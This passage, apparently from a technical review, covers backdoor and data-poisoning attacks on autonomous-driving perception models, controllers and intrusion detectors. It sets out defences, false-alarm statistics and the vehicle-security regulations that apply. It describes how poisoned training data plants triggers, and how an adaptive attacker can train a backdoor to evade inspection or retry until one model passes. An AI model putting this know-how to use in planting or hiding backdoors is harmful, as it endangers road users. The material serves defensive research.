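| SCNN | 1.2° | 0.8° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 0.6° | 25.7° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 0.5° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 2.7° | 24.0° |

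The figures for trojaned models are averages over five amounts of poison. Even the smallest amount, 20 images or 0.6% of the data, produced angles of 16° to 25°. Each test used only 50 images. The angle also appears to be measured in the image, so 23° doesn't mean that the car would steer 23° off course. But the attack also worked outdoors, where a small unmanned vehicle detected a right-hand bend as a left-hand one and drove into the trees beside the road.

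A second version of the attack used images that looked clean and had correct lane markings. They turned into poisoned images only when the training software shrank them to the model's input size, so a second person checking the labels would have found nothing wrong. This version produced angles of 21° to 35°.

This version has a remedy that takes little computing time, at least for a carmaker that runs its own training. Han and colleagues accept that a defender could spot the poison in the shrunken images, but they think few would look, because the shrinking happens inside the training software. A program could save those images and compare each one with a copy shrunk by a different method. At 10 ms per image, this would take 36 seconds for the whole training set. Han and colleagues suggest a similar comparison but left testing to later work.

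The repairs that Han and colleagues tested failed. The trojan survived light pruning, and heavier pruning ruined the model's accuracy on all images. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbours, left the cones visible. They ruled out Neural Cleanse and STRIP because those defences need output classes, which lane detection doesn't have. An image check that looks for unnatural detail, as CleaNN does, would probably miss the cones too, since real cones look like any other object on the road.

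### Trojans that overload or blind an object detector

Researchers usually score object detectors by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the real objects and falls as it draws more false boxes. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) built two kinds of trojan that make this score collapse. One floods the output with false boxes, and the other makes the detector miss nearly all objects. They assumed the attacker controls the whole training process, as a dishonest supplier would.

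| Detector | Effect of trojan | Score without trigger | Score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Flood of false boxes | 35.8 | 0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Objects disappear | 36.0 | 6.6 |
| YOLOv5 | Flood of false boxes | 34.5 | 2.1 |
| YOLOv5 | Objects disappear | 34.1 | 8.5 |

Untampered versions scored 37.4 and 35.3 on ordinary images, so a buyer would have seen only a small drop in score. Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair YOLOv5 by fine-tuning it on clean images and by pruning it. Neither restored the score with the trigger present, which stayed below 13 after fine-tuning.

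These results are less specific to driving than the paper's title suggests. The images come from COCO and VOC, two general collections of everyday photographs. The tests with real objects covered distances of only 1 to 5 metres. Printed triggers worked in 52% to 61% of frames at the nearest position and in none at the farthest. A real basketball worked in an average of 75% of frames across the five distances, but only 41% at the farthest. A car at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in about a third of a second, so a trigger with that range would take effect very late.

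The scoring also gives more weight to attacks that affect many objects at once. In a frame with ten objects, a trojan that hides one pedestrian might lower the score by only about a tenth. For a car, that could be worse than a complete detection failure, because the rest of the scene still looks normal and the software is less likely to detect a fault.

### Controllers and driving models

A trojan doesn't even need a neural network. The simplest cruise controllers compute an acceleration command from e, the difference between the actual and the desired distance to the car ahead:

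command = Kₚ · e + Kᵢ · (sum of e over time) + K_d · (rate of change of e).

Engineers often derive a PID controller's three constants from recorded drives. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues show in *BADControl* that altered recordings can produce constants that work well in normal traffic but make the car overreact when the vehicle ahead speeds up and slows down in a certain rhythm. They also attacked LQR controllers, which use several measurements at once.

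In simulated motorway driving, the car with the poisoned controller crashed in every run in which the attacker's acceleration reached 3.5 m/s². With gentler manoeuvres, it crashed in 33% of runs with PID and 78% with LQR. With clean controllers, it never crashed. Tests on small laboratory robots gave similar results. In a lane-keeping test, the poisoned PID controller put the car 62% of its width, about 1.3 metres, into the next lane.

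In the cruise-control attack, the trigger is a movement that lasts several seconds, so a check on individual camera images can't find it. The lane-keeping attack uses patches placed at regular intervals on the road, which such a check might detect. Testing the cruise controllers in simulation didn't help much. Burbano and colleagues ran Acero, a program that searches for dangerous manoeuvres, for more than 15 hours on each controller. It found one crash for PID and none for LQR, because it always tries to bring the cars closer together, whereas this attack requires them to move apart first.

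Controllers are much easier to protect than neural networks because they have few parameters. An engineer with a model of the car can calculate how strongly the controller amplifies each frequency in seconds on an ordinary computer. A sharp peak in amplification would be a reason to reject the controller. The two defences that Burbano and colleagues propose lower this peak during tuning, so they add no computation in the car.

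The simpler defence, regularisation, penalises large values during tuning. Converted from decibels, the highest amplification fell from 1.5 to 1.1 for the PID cruise controller and from 2.5 to 1.5 for PID lane keeping. For LQR lane keeping it fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but for the LQR cruise controller it stayed at 5.2. The second defence, designed for LQR, looks for constants that

minimise the normal driving error, while keeping the amplification below γ for every possible change to the data of up to ε per value.

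This gives a mathematical guarantee against any poisoning within that limit, even by an adaptive attacker. A carmaker has to choose ε without knowing how much an attacker has changed, and a large ε will probably make the controller more sluggish.

At the other extreme, driving models that turn camera images directly into a path have millions or billions of weights. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attacker could gain from controlling one. The attack uses changing pictures on a screen, mounted on a vehicle ahead, to mislead models that nobody has tampered with, so it isn't a trojan. In simulation, it led each of two driving models to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. A trojan that responded to such pictures could have the same effect, so the defences are worth comparing.

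Sun and colleagues tested local gradient smoothing, which blurs the parts of an image with the sharpest detail. It took 10.7 ms per frame and reduced successful hijackings from 13 of 14 routes to 9. But in four of the five routes where the attack failed, the car had already followed the attacker for 98% or 99% of the way. They report that diffusion-based purification takes about 200 ms per frame, which is too slow for a model that has to decide every 50 ms.

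The smoothing would barely fit into the 13.3 ms left over per frame in the earlier example, and a car's chip could well be slower than the laboratory computer. It also relies on the trigger having sharp detail. A plain yellow sticker has sharp edges but no detail inside them, so the smoothing might leave most of it untouched. The two-step check in *TrustVLA* seems better suited to driving models, because it runs its compute-heavy search only on suspicious frames.

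### Could the rest of the car notice?

A car can also look for errors in a model's output by checking it against repeated views of the same scene, other kinds of sensor and, often, a map. The table gives the likely strengths of five such checks, inferred from how they work because the studies above didn't test them.

| Check | Would probably catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across frames | Triggers that work only at some distances; lanes that bend suddenly | Triggers that work from first sight; slow drift |
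| Camera against lidar and radar | Hidden or invented objects | Misread signs |
| Camera against map | Misread permanent signs; lanes that bend the wrong way | Temporary signs, roadworks, moving objects |
| Position against planned route | A diverted journey, after the first wrong turn | Anything that happens on the right road |
| Limits on manoeuvres | Violent steering or braking | Failing to stop; gentle drift |

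All five need very little computation, because the car has already processed the sensor data. Checking 300 camera boxes against 100 lidar objects takes 30,000 simple comparisons, far fewer operations than one pass through even a small network.

#### Across frames

Taking a majority vote over several frames can make an attack more reliable. Suppose a trigger works in 75% of frames, the average for Zhang and colleagues' basketball trigger, and that frames are independent. A vote over 11 frames then raises the attack's success rate from 75% to 97%.

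Checking for disagreement between frames works better. If the car raised an alarm whenever at least two of ten frames differed from the most common answer, it would catch this trigger about 76% of the time. With a clean classifier that is right in 99% of frames, it would raise a false alarm for only 0.4% of signs. These figures assume that frames are independent. Successive frames are similar, so both the trigger and the classifier's ordinary mistakes tend to persist, and the check would do worse.

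Tracking software, which follows each object from frame to frame, already provides some protection. An attack may have to fool the detector more than 98% of the time before the tracker's output changes, according to earlier work cited in Gu and colleagues' survey of latency attacks. The basketball reached 98% at only one of the five distances.

To check a detected lane, the car can shift the curve from the last frame by the distance it has driven and compare it with the new one. Han and colleagues' trojan becomes active at a certain distance from the cones, so the detected lane should jump at that point. The car could then follow the old curve for a second or so while it slows down. A trojan that bends the lane by a fraction of a degree per frame would get past this check, but comparing the lane with a map would reveal the growing error.

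#### Across sensors

Lidar and radar measure distance and don't depend on the camera's model, so they would still detect a pedestrian that a trojaned camera model has hidden. But they can't read signs, so if the model reads the stop sign with the sticker as "80 km/h", only the map or another car's earlier observation could reveal the error.

The car also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker who fools only the camera can't hide a pedestrian, but can stop the car by making the camera report one who isn't there. Braking only when two sensors agree reduces the harm from false obstacles but increases the harm from hidden ones. A sensible compromise might be to slow down gently on one report and brake hard on two, although gentle braking may not stop the car in time for a real pedestrian.

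Agreement between sensors is also weaker evidence if they share a weakness. Many developers could save money by using the camera model's output to label lidar data, but a trojan in the camera model might then pass into the lidar model. An attacker can also target both sensors at once. Sun and colleagues cite studies in which physical objects caused matching errors in camera and lidar, and in which attackers shaped false lidar signals to agree with the camera. They recommend that future defences compare vision with maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors over longer stretches of driving.

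Their own attack would be a good test. It makes the car go straight on where its route turns left, so comparing the car's position with the route would reveal the problem within seconds. But cars also miss turns because of roadworks or traffic, and the navigation system then plans a new route. A useful alarm would have to count repeated departures from the route with no cause the car can detect.

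#### Limits on manoeuvres

A separate program can refuse commands that no sensible driver would give. At 100 km/h, a limit of 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration rules out any curve with a radius under about 257 metres. This would stop a sudden swerve. But it would still allow an ordinary lane change into an occupied lane, because a car can move a full lane (3.6 metres) sideways in under four seconds at only 1 m/s².

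Hijacked driving can look normal. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the diverted cars braked hard less often and followed slightly smoother paths than cars that drove the same routes without an attack. Driving past a stop sign at a steady speed isn't an unusual manoeuvre either.

Limits based on the surroundings are more useful than limits on the car's own movement. In one of Burbano and colleagues' simulated crashes, the car sped up to 100 km/h even though the attacker's vehicle ahead had begun to brake. An emergency brake that monitors only distance and closing speed would probably have activated. They assumed the car had no such system, so their crash rates may overstate the danger to a modern car.

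### Poisoning that makes the software slow

Some trojans delay the car's processing. The attack in *Detector Collapse* does this by producing a flood of false boxes, so the step that removes duplicate detections, described earlier, takes longer. Simple software compares every pair of boxes, so n candidate boxes need up to n(n − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons. That is 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 312 million for 25,000.

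Zhang and colleagues report that a triggered image takes, on average, about 7 to 10 times as long to process. These averages understate the effect on hardware like a car's because times from a slow general-purpose processor dominate them. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, YOLOv5's processing time rose 22-fold, from 6.3 ms to 137.5 ms. At 30 frames a second, a car would miss the next four frames.

Other evidence suggests such delays are harder to cause. Gu and colleagues report that Monteuuis and colleagues independently re-tested four attacks that flood detectors through altered images, without a trojan, on 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. The attacks didn't carry over from one model version to another, and the researchers concluded that none could cause a delay of even 100 ms if the duplicate removal ran on a graphics processor. They based this conclusion on timing artificial sets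 of boxes, and it conflicts with the 137.5 ms that Zhang and colleagues measured. Different software settings could explain the gap. A trojan also doesn't need to carry over between versions, since whoever trains the model knows exactly which version the car will run.

#### Where to put the limit

A fixed limit on the number of boxes keeps the computing time predictable if it applies before duplicate removal, the computationally heavy step. With at most 1,000 boxes, duplicate removal never needs more than about 500,000 comparisons. The limit works even if the carmaker hasn't detected the trojan and knows nothing about it.

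Gu and colleagues point out that a popular setting in YOLO software limits only how many boxes come out of duplicate removal. Reducing it from 300 to 10 made the four attacks look harmless in the re-test because the software could report no more than ten boxes, but duplicate removal took just as much work as before. Newer YOLO versions have a lower limit on how many boxes go in, at 8,000 for YOLOv8 compared with 25,000 for YOLOv5.

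The tracker, which is the next stage, needs its own limit. It compares every new box with every object it already follows, and it keeps each object for a while after the detector stops reporting it. If the detector reports up to 300 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps each for 30 frames, the tracker could follow 9,000 objects and make 2.7 million comparisons per frame. An attack called SlowTrack caused this kind of growth on a Jetson AGX Orin, where it raised the average number of followed objects from about 20 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 ms. It still worked when the detector was limited to 500 boxes. Limiting the tracker to 200 objects would cap the work at 60,000 comparisons per frame.

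Limiting the number of candidate boxes keeps processing within the deadline, but the software may drop a real pedestrian. When there are too many boxes, it keeps those with the highest scores, and the trojan in *Detector Collapse* gives its false boxes high scores. But reaching the limit is a strong warning, and checking for it takes almost no computation. If the number of candidate boxes suddenly jumps from the usual 100 to 1,000, the car can switch to lidar and radar and slow down.

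#### Networks with variable running time

Some networks save time by stopping early on easy images, but poisoned training can prevent this. Suppose such a network takes 8 ms on average and 20 ms when it runs to the end. A carmaker that schedules other tasks in the 12 ms saved will miss deadlines after an attack. If it always reserves 20 ms, the attacker can only waste energy. Stopping early then still saves power, but it frees no time that a defence could safely use.

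Another form of poisoning raises a network's energy use. Some chips save energy by skipping zeros in the network's internal values, and the poisoning makes the network produce fewer zeros. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment on a simulated chip in which an attacker who controlled 5% to 15% of the training updates raised energy use by up to 57%, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points. The increase affects every image, so a carmaker could find it by measuring power on a test bench and comparing it with the previous version. A later attack raises energy use only when a trigger is present, so the bench test would miss it. Ordinary graphics processors usually don't skip zeros, so neither attack would raise their energy use much. For a chip that does skip them, the carmaker can design the cooling for the case in which no zeros are skipped.

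### Can poisoned data disable an intrusion detector?

A model that watches the car's internal network needs to be tested on whether it recognises attacks and, separately, on whether it still does so after someone has poisoned its training data. A high score on the first test is very weak evidence of a high score on the second, because a trojaned detector can catch 99.9% of the attacks in a test set and still miss every attack by the person who planted the trojan.

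The timings by Andreica and colleagues, described earlier, show that decision trees can keep up with network traffic on a small microcontroller, but not how poisoned data would affect them. The closest evidence is Severi and colleagues' repair of a network-traffic classifier, which weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

Many detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like raise an alarm when a message sequence differs too much from the recordings they learned from. An attacker can raise the alarm threshold by poisoning those recordings. Suppose a developer has 100,000 recorded sequences and sets the threshold so that 0.1% of them, or 100, score above it. If an attacker adds 150 sequences with a very high difference score of 5, they take up the top 150 places and the threshold rises to 5. Anything that scores less now passes as normal, even though the attacker added only about 0.15%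 of the data. The developer can easily prevent this by setting the threshold on a separate recording made on a trusted test bench.

Small detectors also have an advantage over camera models because people can read them. A decision tree with 500 end points contains 500 rules of the form "if the message has this identifier and this value, call it normal". An engineer can compare these rules with the carmaker's specification of which messages exist and what values they may carry. A rule that accepts an impossible braking value would stand out. This check is harder for a random forest with hundreds of trees, and harder still for a neural network.

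Certified voting was far too slow for camera models but is realistic here. At about 1 microsecond per tree, 100 trees take 100 microseconds, half of the typical gap between messages. If 90 trees classify a message as an attack and 10 classify it as normal, adding or removing up to 39 training messages cannot change the result. An attacker could easily insert more than that, so the developer should keep each recorded drive whole and assign it to a single tree, which makes the guarantee cover 39 drives instead. The trees also have to fit into the chip's memory, and each is trained on only a hundredth of the data, so they may miss rarer attacks.

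Some checks need no training data, so an attacker has no data to poison. For example, many messages on a car's network arrive at fixed intervals. If the brake unit sends a message every 10 ms and two arrive 3 ms apart, someone may have inserted one. The check takes one subtraction and one comparison per message. It would miss an attacker who has taken over the brake unit itself and sends false values on schedule, so the car still needs a detector that checks the content of messages.

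## What would a defence have to achieve to be fit for a car?

A defence fit for a car would have to meet its deadline for every frame, leave ordinary driving almost undisturbed and give the planner something useful to act on when it flags a sign. It would also have to work against triggers its developers have never seen and attackers who have studied it. Vehicle regulations require carmakers to assess security risks and test their protections, but largely let them choose the limits.

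### The requirements

The table turns these aims into limits that an engineer could test. The numbers are for the running example, which has one camera at 30 frames a second and 13.3 ms to spare per frame. Some requirements come from published sources. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rules on vehicle cybersecurity, requires carmakers to manage risks from suppliers and to keep data for investigating attacks. Ahlers and colleagues argue that a car needs the correct label for a flagged sign. The entries marked "inferred" follow from the timings and experiments described earlier, and a carmaker could reasonably choose other numbers.

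| Stage | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The carmaker can trace every image and purchased model to its source | UNECE for supplier risks in general; inferred for images and models |
| Training | Clean accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points overall and 1 point in any class | Inferred |
| Before installation | Inspection covers the exact quantised and compiled file | Inferred |
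| Driving | The defence finishes within 13.3 ms, whatever the camera sees | Inferred |
| Driving | It uses a fixed amount of memory, and its heat never slows the driving software | Inferred |
| Driving | A flagged sign still gets a correct label or another safe response | Ahlers and colleagues for the label; inferred for other responses |
| Driving | False alarms make the car slow down at most once in 1,000 hours | Inferred |
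| Driving | The defence works against unseen triggers and adaptive attackers | Inferred |
| Driving | Every limit holds in each country and type of weather, and after each update | Inferred |
| Driving | The car records alarms for investigators | UNECE |

A defence needs a separate limit on lost accuracy for each class, because an average can hide a large loss on one kind of sign. Checking these limits takes many images. If an error doesn't occur in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. A defence that causes no new errors on 300 stop signs could therefore still cause errors on up to about 1% of stop signs in general.

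### How rare must false alarms be?

A camera at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If a defence checks each frame and wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 1,080 false alarms an hour, or 6,480 in a car with six such cameras. Even a false alarm rate of 0.01% leaves about 11 an hour for each camera.

To raise only one false alarm in 1,000 hours of driving, the defence can wrongly flag only about one frame in 100 million, if frames are independent. That would satisfy most drivers, since someone who drives an hour a day would see one false alarm in almost three years. But a million cars driven that much would still produce 1,000 false alarms a day.

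Published tests are far too small to establish such a rate. A defence that raised no false alarms on the 12,630 test images in GTSRB could still have a true false-alarm rate of 0.024%, or 26 false alarms an hour.

The requirement is easier to meet if the defence makes one decision per sign instead of one per frame. In a car that passes 200 signs an hour, the defence could then raise one false alarm per 200,000 signs and still meet it. Showing that a defence achieves this would still take about 600,000 clean signs without an alarm.

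The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on what the car does after an alarm. If it only saves a 12 KB picture for later inspection, 1,080 false alarms an hour use 13 MB of storage and disturb nobody. Slowing down that often would make the car unusable. A developer could therefore set a low threshold for saving pictures and a much higher one for changing how the car drives.

### Why almost every alarm would be false

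Suppose one frame in a billion contains a trigger, and a defence detects 99% of triggers but raises a false alarm on 0.01% of clean frames. In a billion frames, it raises on average 0.99 real alarms and 100,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 100,000 is real.

Catching more triggers would hardly increase the share of alarms that are real. Even if the defence caught every trigger, about one alarm in 100,000 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise that share to one in 10,000.

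The figure of one frame in a billion is invented. Nobody knows the true rate, and it would vary from place to place. If an attack in one town put a trigger in one frame in 10,000, about half the alarms there would be real. A carmaker that knew of the attack could reasonably let cars respond more strongly there than elsewhere.

### What successive frames add

Evidence from several frames could solve this problem if the defence's errors were independent. Each alarm changes the odds that a trigger is present:

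odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate).

In the example, the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,900. One alarm raises the odds of a real trigger from one in a billion to about one in 100,000. An alarm in the next frame multiplies the odds by 9,900 again, which raises the chance of a real trigger to about 9%. A third alarm raises it to 99.9%, so the car would need only a tenth of a second of video.

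But errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, as when a shadow on the sign causes a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm is followed by another 90% of the time. The second and third alarms then each multiply the odds by only 0.99 ÷ 0.9 = 1.1. After three alarms, about one case in 83,000 is real, which is hardly better than after one.

A defence that misses a trigger in one frame also tends to miss it in the next, so checking three frames wouldn't cut a 1% miss rate to one in a million, as it would if the misses were independent.

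The 90% is also invented, but a developer can measure the real figure by counting how often one false alarm follows another in recordings. Observations made under different conditions help more than extra frames. The car could compare a distant view of the sign with a close one, or the carmaker could compare pictures from cars that passed it on different days, when the shadow will have moved but the sticker will still be on the sign.

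### Is a natural trojan a false alarm?

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* counts a pattern as a natural trojan (an accidental shortcut) only if a person would still recognise the original object. Turning the 3 on a 30 km/h sign into an 8 therefore doesn't count, because a person would also read 80.

The researchers searched 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 natural trojans, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong answer on 93.82% of 50,000 test images. For comparison, a planted trigger in another model covered 4.6%. The researchers conclude that natural trojans are as dangerous as planted ones.

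Results for traffic signs are less alarming. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment that optimised small patches, each covering 5% to 15% of a sign, to fool models from the TrojAI programme. Some patches on trojaned models imitated the planted trigger. None of the other patches succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers nearly always worked. A success rate somewhat below 80% would still be a serious problem in a car.

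Estimates of how often natural trojans mislead detectors vary widely. *EX-RAY* (2021), which introduced the comparison method described earlier, reports that up to 40% of 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural trojans that were hard to tell from planted ones. For the same round, Reese and colleagues report that only two of 72 clean models were misjudged by at least half the teams. In most rounds, that share was 4% to 14%. The two counts measure different things, since a model can contain an exploitable pattern without fooling most teams' best detectors.

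Flagging a natural trojan is correct when the carmaker is deciding whether to install the model, because a sticker could fool the car whoever caused the weakness. The same alarm is misleading if the carmaker is deciding whether to accuse a supplier of sabotage. *EX-RAY* argues that developers shouldn't be blamed for weaknesses that come from real similarities between classes. An inspector could print the pattern that triggers the weakness, put it on a real sign and check whether it works at driving distances. If it doesn't, the carmaker has much less reason to reject the model.

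Natural trojans also need different remedies, because there are no poisoned images to remove. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) points out that anti-backdoor learning can't defend against them, because it relies on the model learning poisoned examples unusually fast. The researchers who found the 315 natural trojans report that retraining removed the kinds they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. That loss could still be far more than the 0.1 points allowed in the table.

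Strengthening a model can also make it harder to inspect. In some TrojAI rounds, the clean models that most teams misjudged tended to have had stronger adversarial training. Reese and colleagues don't claim that this training caused the mistakes, but a carmaker should test its inspection method on models trained the way it trains its own.

### An attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attacker can make evasion part of the training. The two sums described at the start, one for clean accuracy and one for the trojan, then gain a third term:

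minimise Σ L(F(x; θ), y) + Σ L(F(T(x); θ), t) + μ · (suspicion score of the triggered images).

The suspicion score is whatever the defence measures, and μ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evading the defence. If the defence caps large internal features, for example, this training favours a trojan that works with smaller ones. A defence that catches every existing attack may therefore fail against a new one designed to evade it.

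An attacker can also succeed by trial and error. Suppose an inspection misses 5% of trojaned models, and which ones it misses is a matter of chance. An attacker with a copy of the inspection software could train 60 models and test them all. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95.

At half an hour per model, this takes 30 hours on one graphics card. The attacker then supplies only the model that passed.

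A carmaker can make this harder by keeping its inspection software on its own servers and limiting how many models a supplier may submit. It can't protect a check inside the car in the same way, because an attacker can buy the car and try to copy its software. UNECE lists extracting software from vehicles among the threats that carmakers must consider. Randomising the check's settings for each sign would stop the attacker from tuning a trigger to one setting, but the attacker could train against the whole range of settings.

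A useful test of a defence is how conspicuous a trigger has to be to get past it. If the attacker has to replace a 5 cm sticker with one that covers half the sign, drivers and road crews can notice the attack much more easily. No defence can protect against every change to a sign, since someone who covers a stop sign with a real 80 km/h sign would fool human drivers as well.

### What the regulations and standards require

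UN Regulation 155 comes closest to a legal duty to consider poisoning. An authority must refuse to approve a vehicle type if the carmaker hasn't done an exhaustive risk assessment, which has to cover a list of threats and "any other relevant risk". The list includes software manipulated before an update, and supplied hardware or software designed to enable an attack. A trojaned model fits both descriptions, though neither mentions training data. That omission probably doesn't excuse a carmaker, because a UN workshop concluded that the list shouldn't become a checklist, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022).

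The regulation also requires "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval, and a report at least once a year on whether the protections still work. Its requirements for vehicle types don't set a detection rate, a false alarm rate or a time limit. Suppliers can't use trade secrets to avoid the authority's checks, because they or the carmaker must give the authority enough information in confidence. That information could help the authority examine a sealed camera unit, but the rule doesn't entitle the carmaker to the model's weights.

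The current version of UN R155 appears to be the text with Supplement 3, in force since January 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) reports that a UN working party adopted a draft Supplement 4 in September 2026 to clarify the regulation's scope. The vote on the draft is due in March 2027.

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. Under its requirements for vehicles, as summarised by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021), the carmaker must protect the integrity and authenticity of each update, protect the numbers that identify the software, and make sure that the car can restore its functions if an update fails. A signed update could meet all these requirements and still contain a trojan. The regulation has changed since 2021, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records questions about how to interpret a newer series of amendments.

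The standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to organise cybersecurity work over a vehicle's life. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to the standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) says the standard focuses on processes and risk management, not on particular tools. A carmaker that follows the standard should therefore assess poisoning where it is a relevant threat, but has to choose its own defence.

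The first edition of ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, was still current in mid-2026. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work on a second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years, with no change in scope. Two companion documents may give more help with testing. According to HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), PAS 8475 covers how rigorous the security work has to be and how feasible an attack is, and TR 8477 covers verification and validation. HORIBA MIRA expected both in early 2026.

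ISO 26262, whose current parts date from 2018, covers functional safety, which means preventing dangerous malfunctions. ISO describes it as complementary to the cybersecurity standard. A safety analysis would treat a missed stop sign as dangerous whatever the cause. But the failure rates that engineers use for random hardware faults are of little use when an attacker chooses when the system fails.

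ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in safety-related vehicle systems. According to ISO, it describes properties a carmaker can use to argue that a system is safe enough, but doesn't detail methods such as deep neural networks. Its scope is harm from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. A trojan would arguably count as a systematic error. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft includes data, metrics, thresholds and system design, all of which matter for a defence against poisoning.

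European law may eventually add more specific duties. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act affects cars through separate vehicle legislation, and that the European Commission would set the detailed requirements in later acts.

### A test on the car's own computer

A carmaker could check the requirements with the following protocol. It is a proposal based on the calculations above, not a procedure from one of these standards.

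1. **Fix the version.** The carmaker freezes the model file, the defence's thresholds and the car's response to an alarm.
2. **Load the computer.** Engineers run the complete driving software on the production computer for ten hours at the highest permitted temperature. They include crowded scenes and images designed to slow the software, and record every frame's processing time, memory use and power.
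3. **Test without triggers.** They replay 3,000 hours of ordinary driving and count false alarms separately for each country and type of weather.
4. **Test physical triggers.** An independent team trains several trojaned models and some clean ones, without telling the developers which are which. It puts the triggers on real signs on a closed track and varies the distance, angle, speed, light, rain and dirt.
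5. **Attack the defence.** Another team gets the defence's code and thresholds, a copy of the computer and a fixed budget. The result is the best attack it finds, not the average.
6. **Repeat after changes.** The carmaker repeats the affected tests whenever it changes the model, the defence or the computer.

The independent team should keep its triggers secret. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that developers can tune driving systems to standard test objects without making them work equally well on real roads. If every test used a yellow square, a defence could pass by detecting only yellow squares. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated attack team or a certification body test an organisation's models before they are used in critical systems.

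Ten hours of testing can't establish worst-case latency. A defence that meets every deadline in that time could still miss one about every three hours. Its design therefore also has to limit the work it does on each frame, for example by checking no more than four signs. The test has to include frames with four or more signs.

The 3,000 hours follow from the same rule. If the car has no false alarms in that time, the carmaker can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below one per 1,000 hours. A hundred computers could replay the recordings in 30 hours. The recordings have to come from many different roads, because driving past the same sign 1,000 times provides little new evidence.

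Separate results for each condition matter because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose the false alarm rate is 0.01% on dry roads and 2% in snow, and 5% of the recordings show snow. The average is only 0.11%, but a driver in snow would have 2,160 false alarms an hour.

On the track, the engineers should count whole approaches to a sign instead of frames. An approach succeeds only if the car responds correctly and in time. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 32 metres to stop, so a correct label that arrives 20 metres before the stop line is too late for normal braking. If all of 59 independent approaches succeed, the carmaker can be 95% confident that the defence works in at least 95% of such approaches. To make the same claim for each additional trigger or type of weather, it needs another 59 successful approaches.

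The engineers should also repeat some approaches with the defence switched off. If the trigger doesn't work at that distance or in that light, the car would have stopped even without the defence, so that approach doesn't test the defence.
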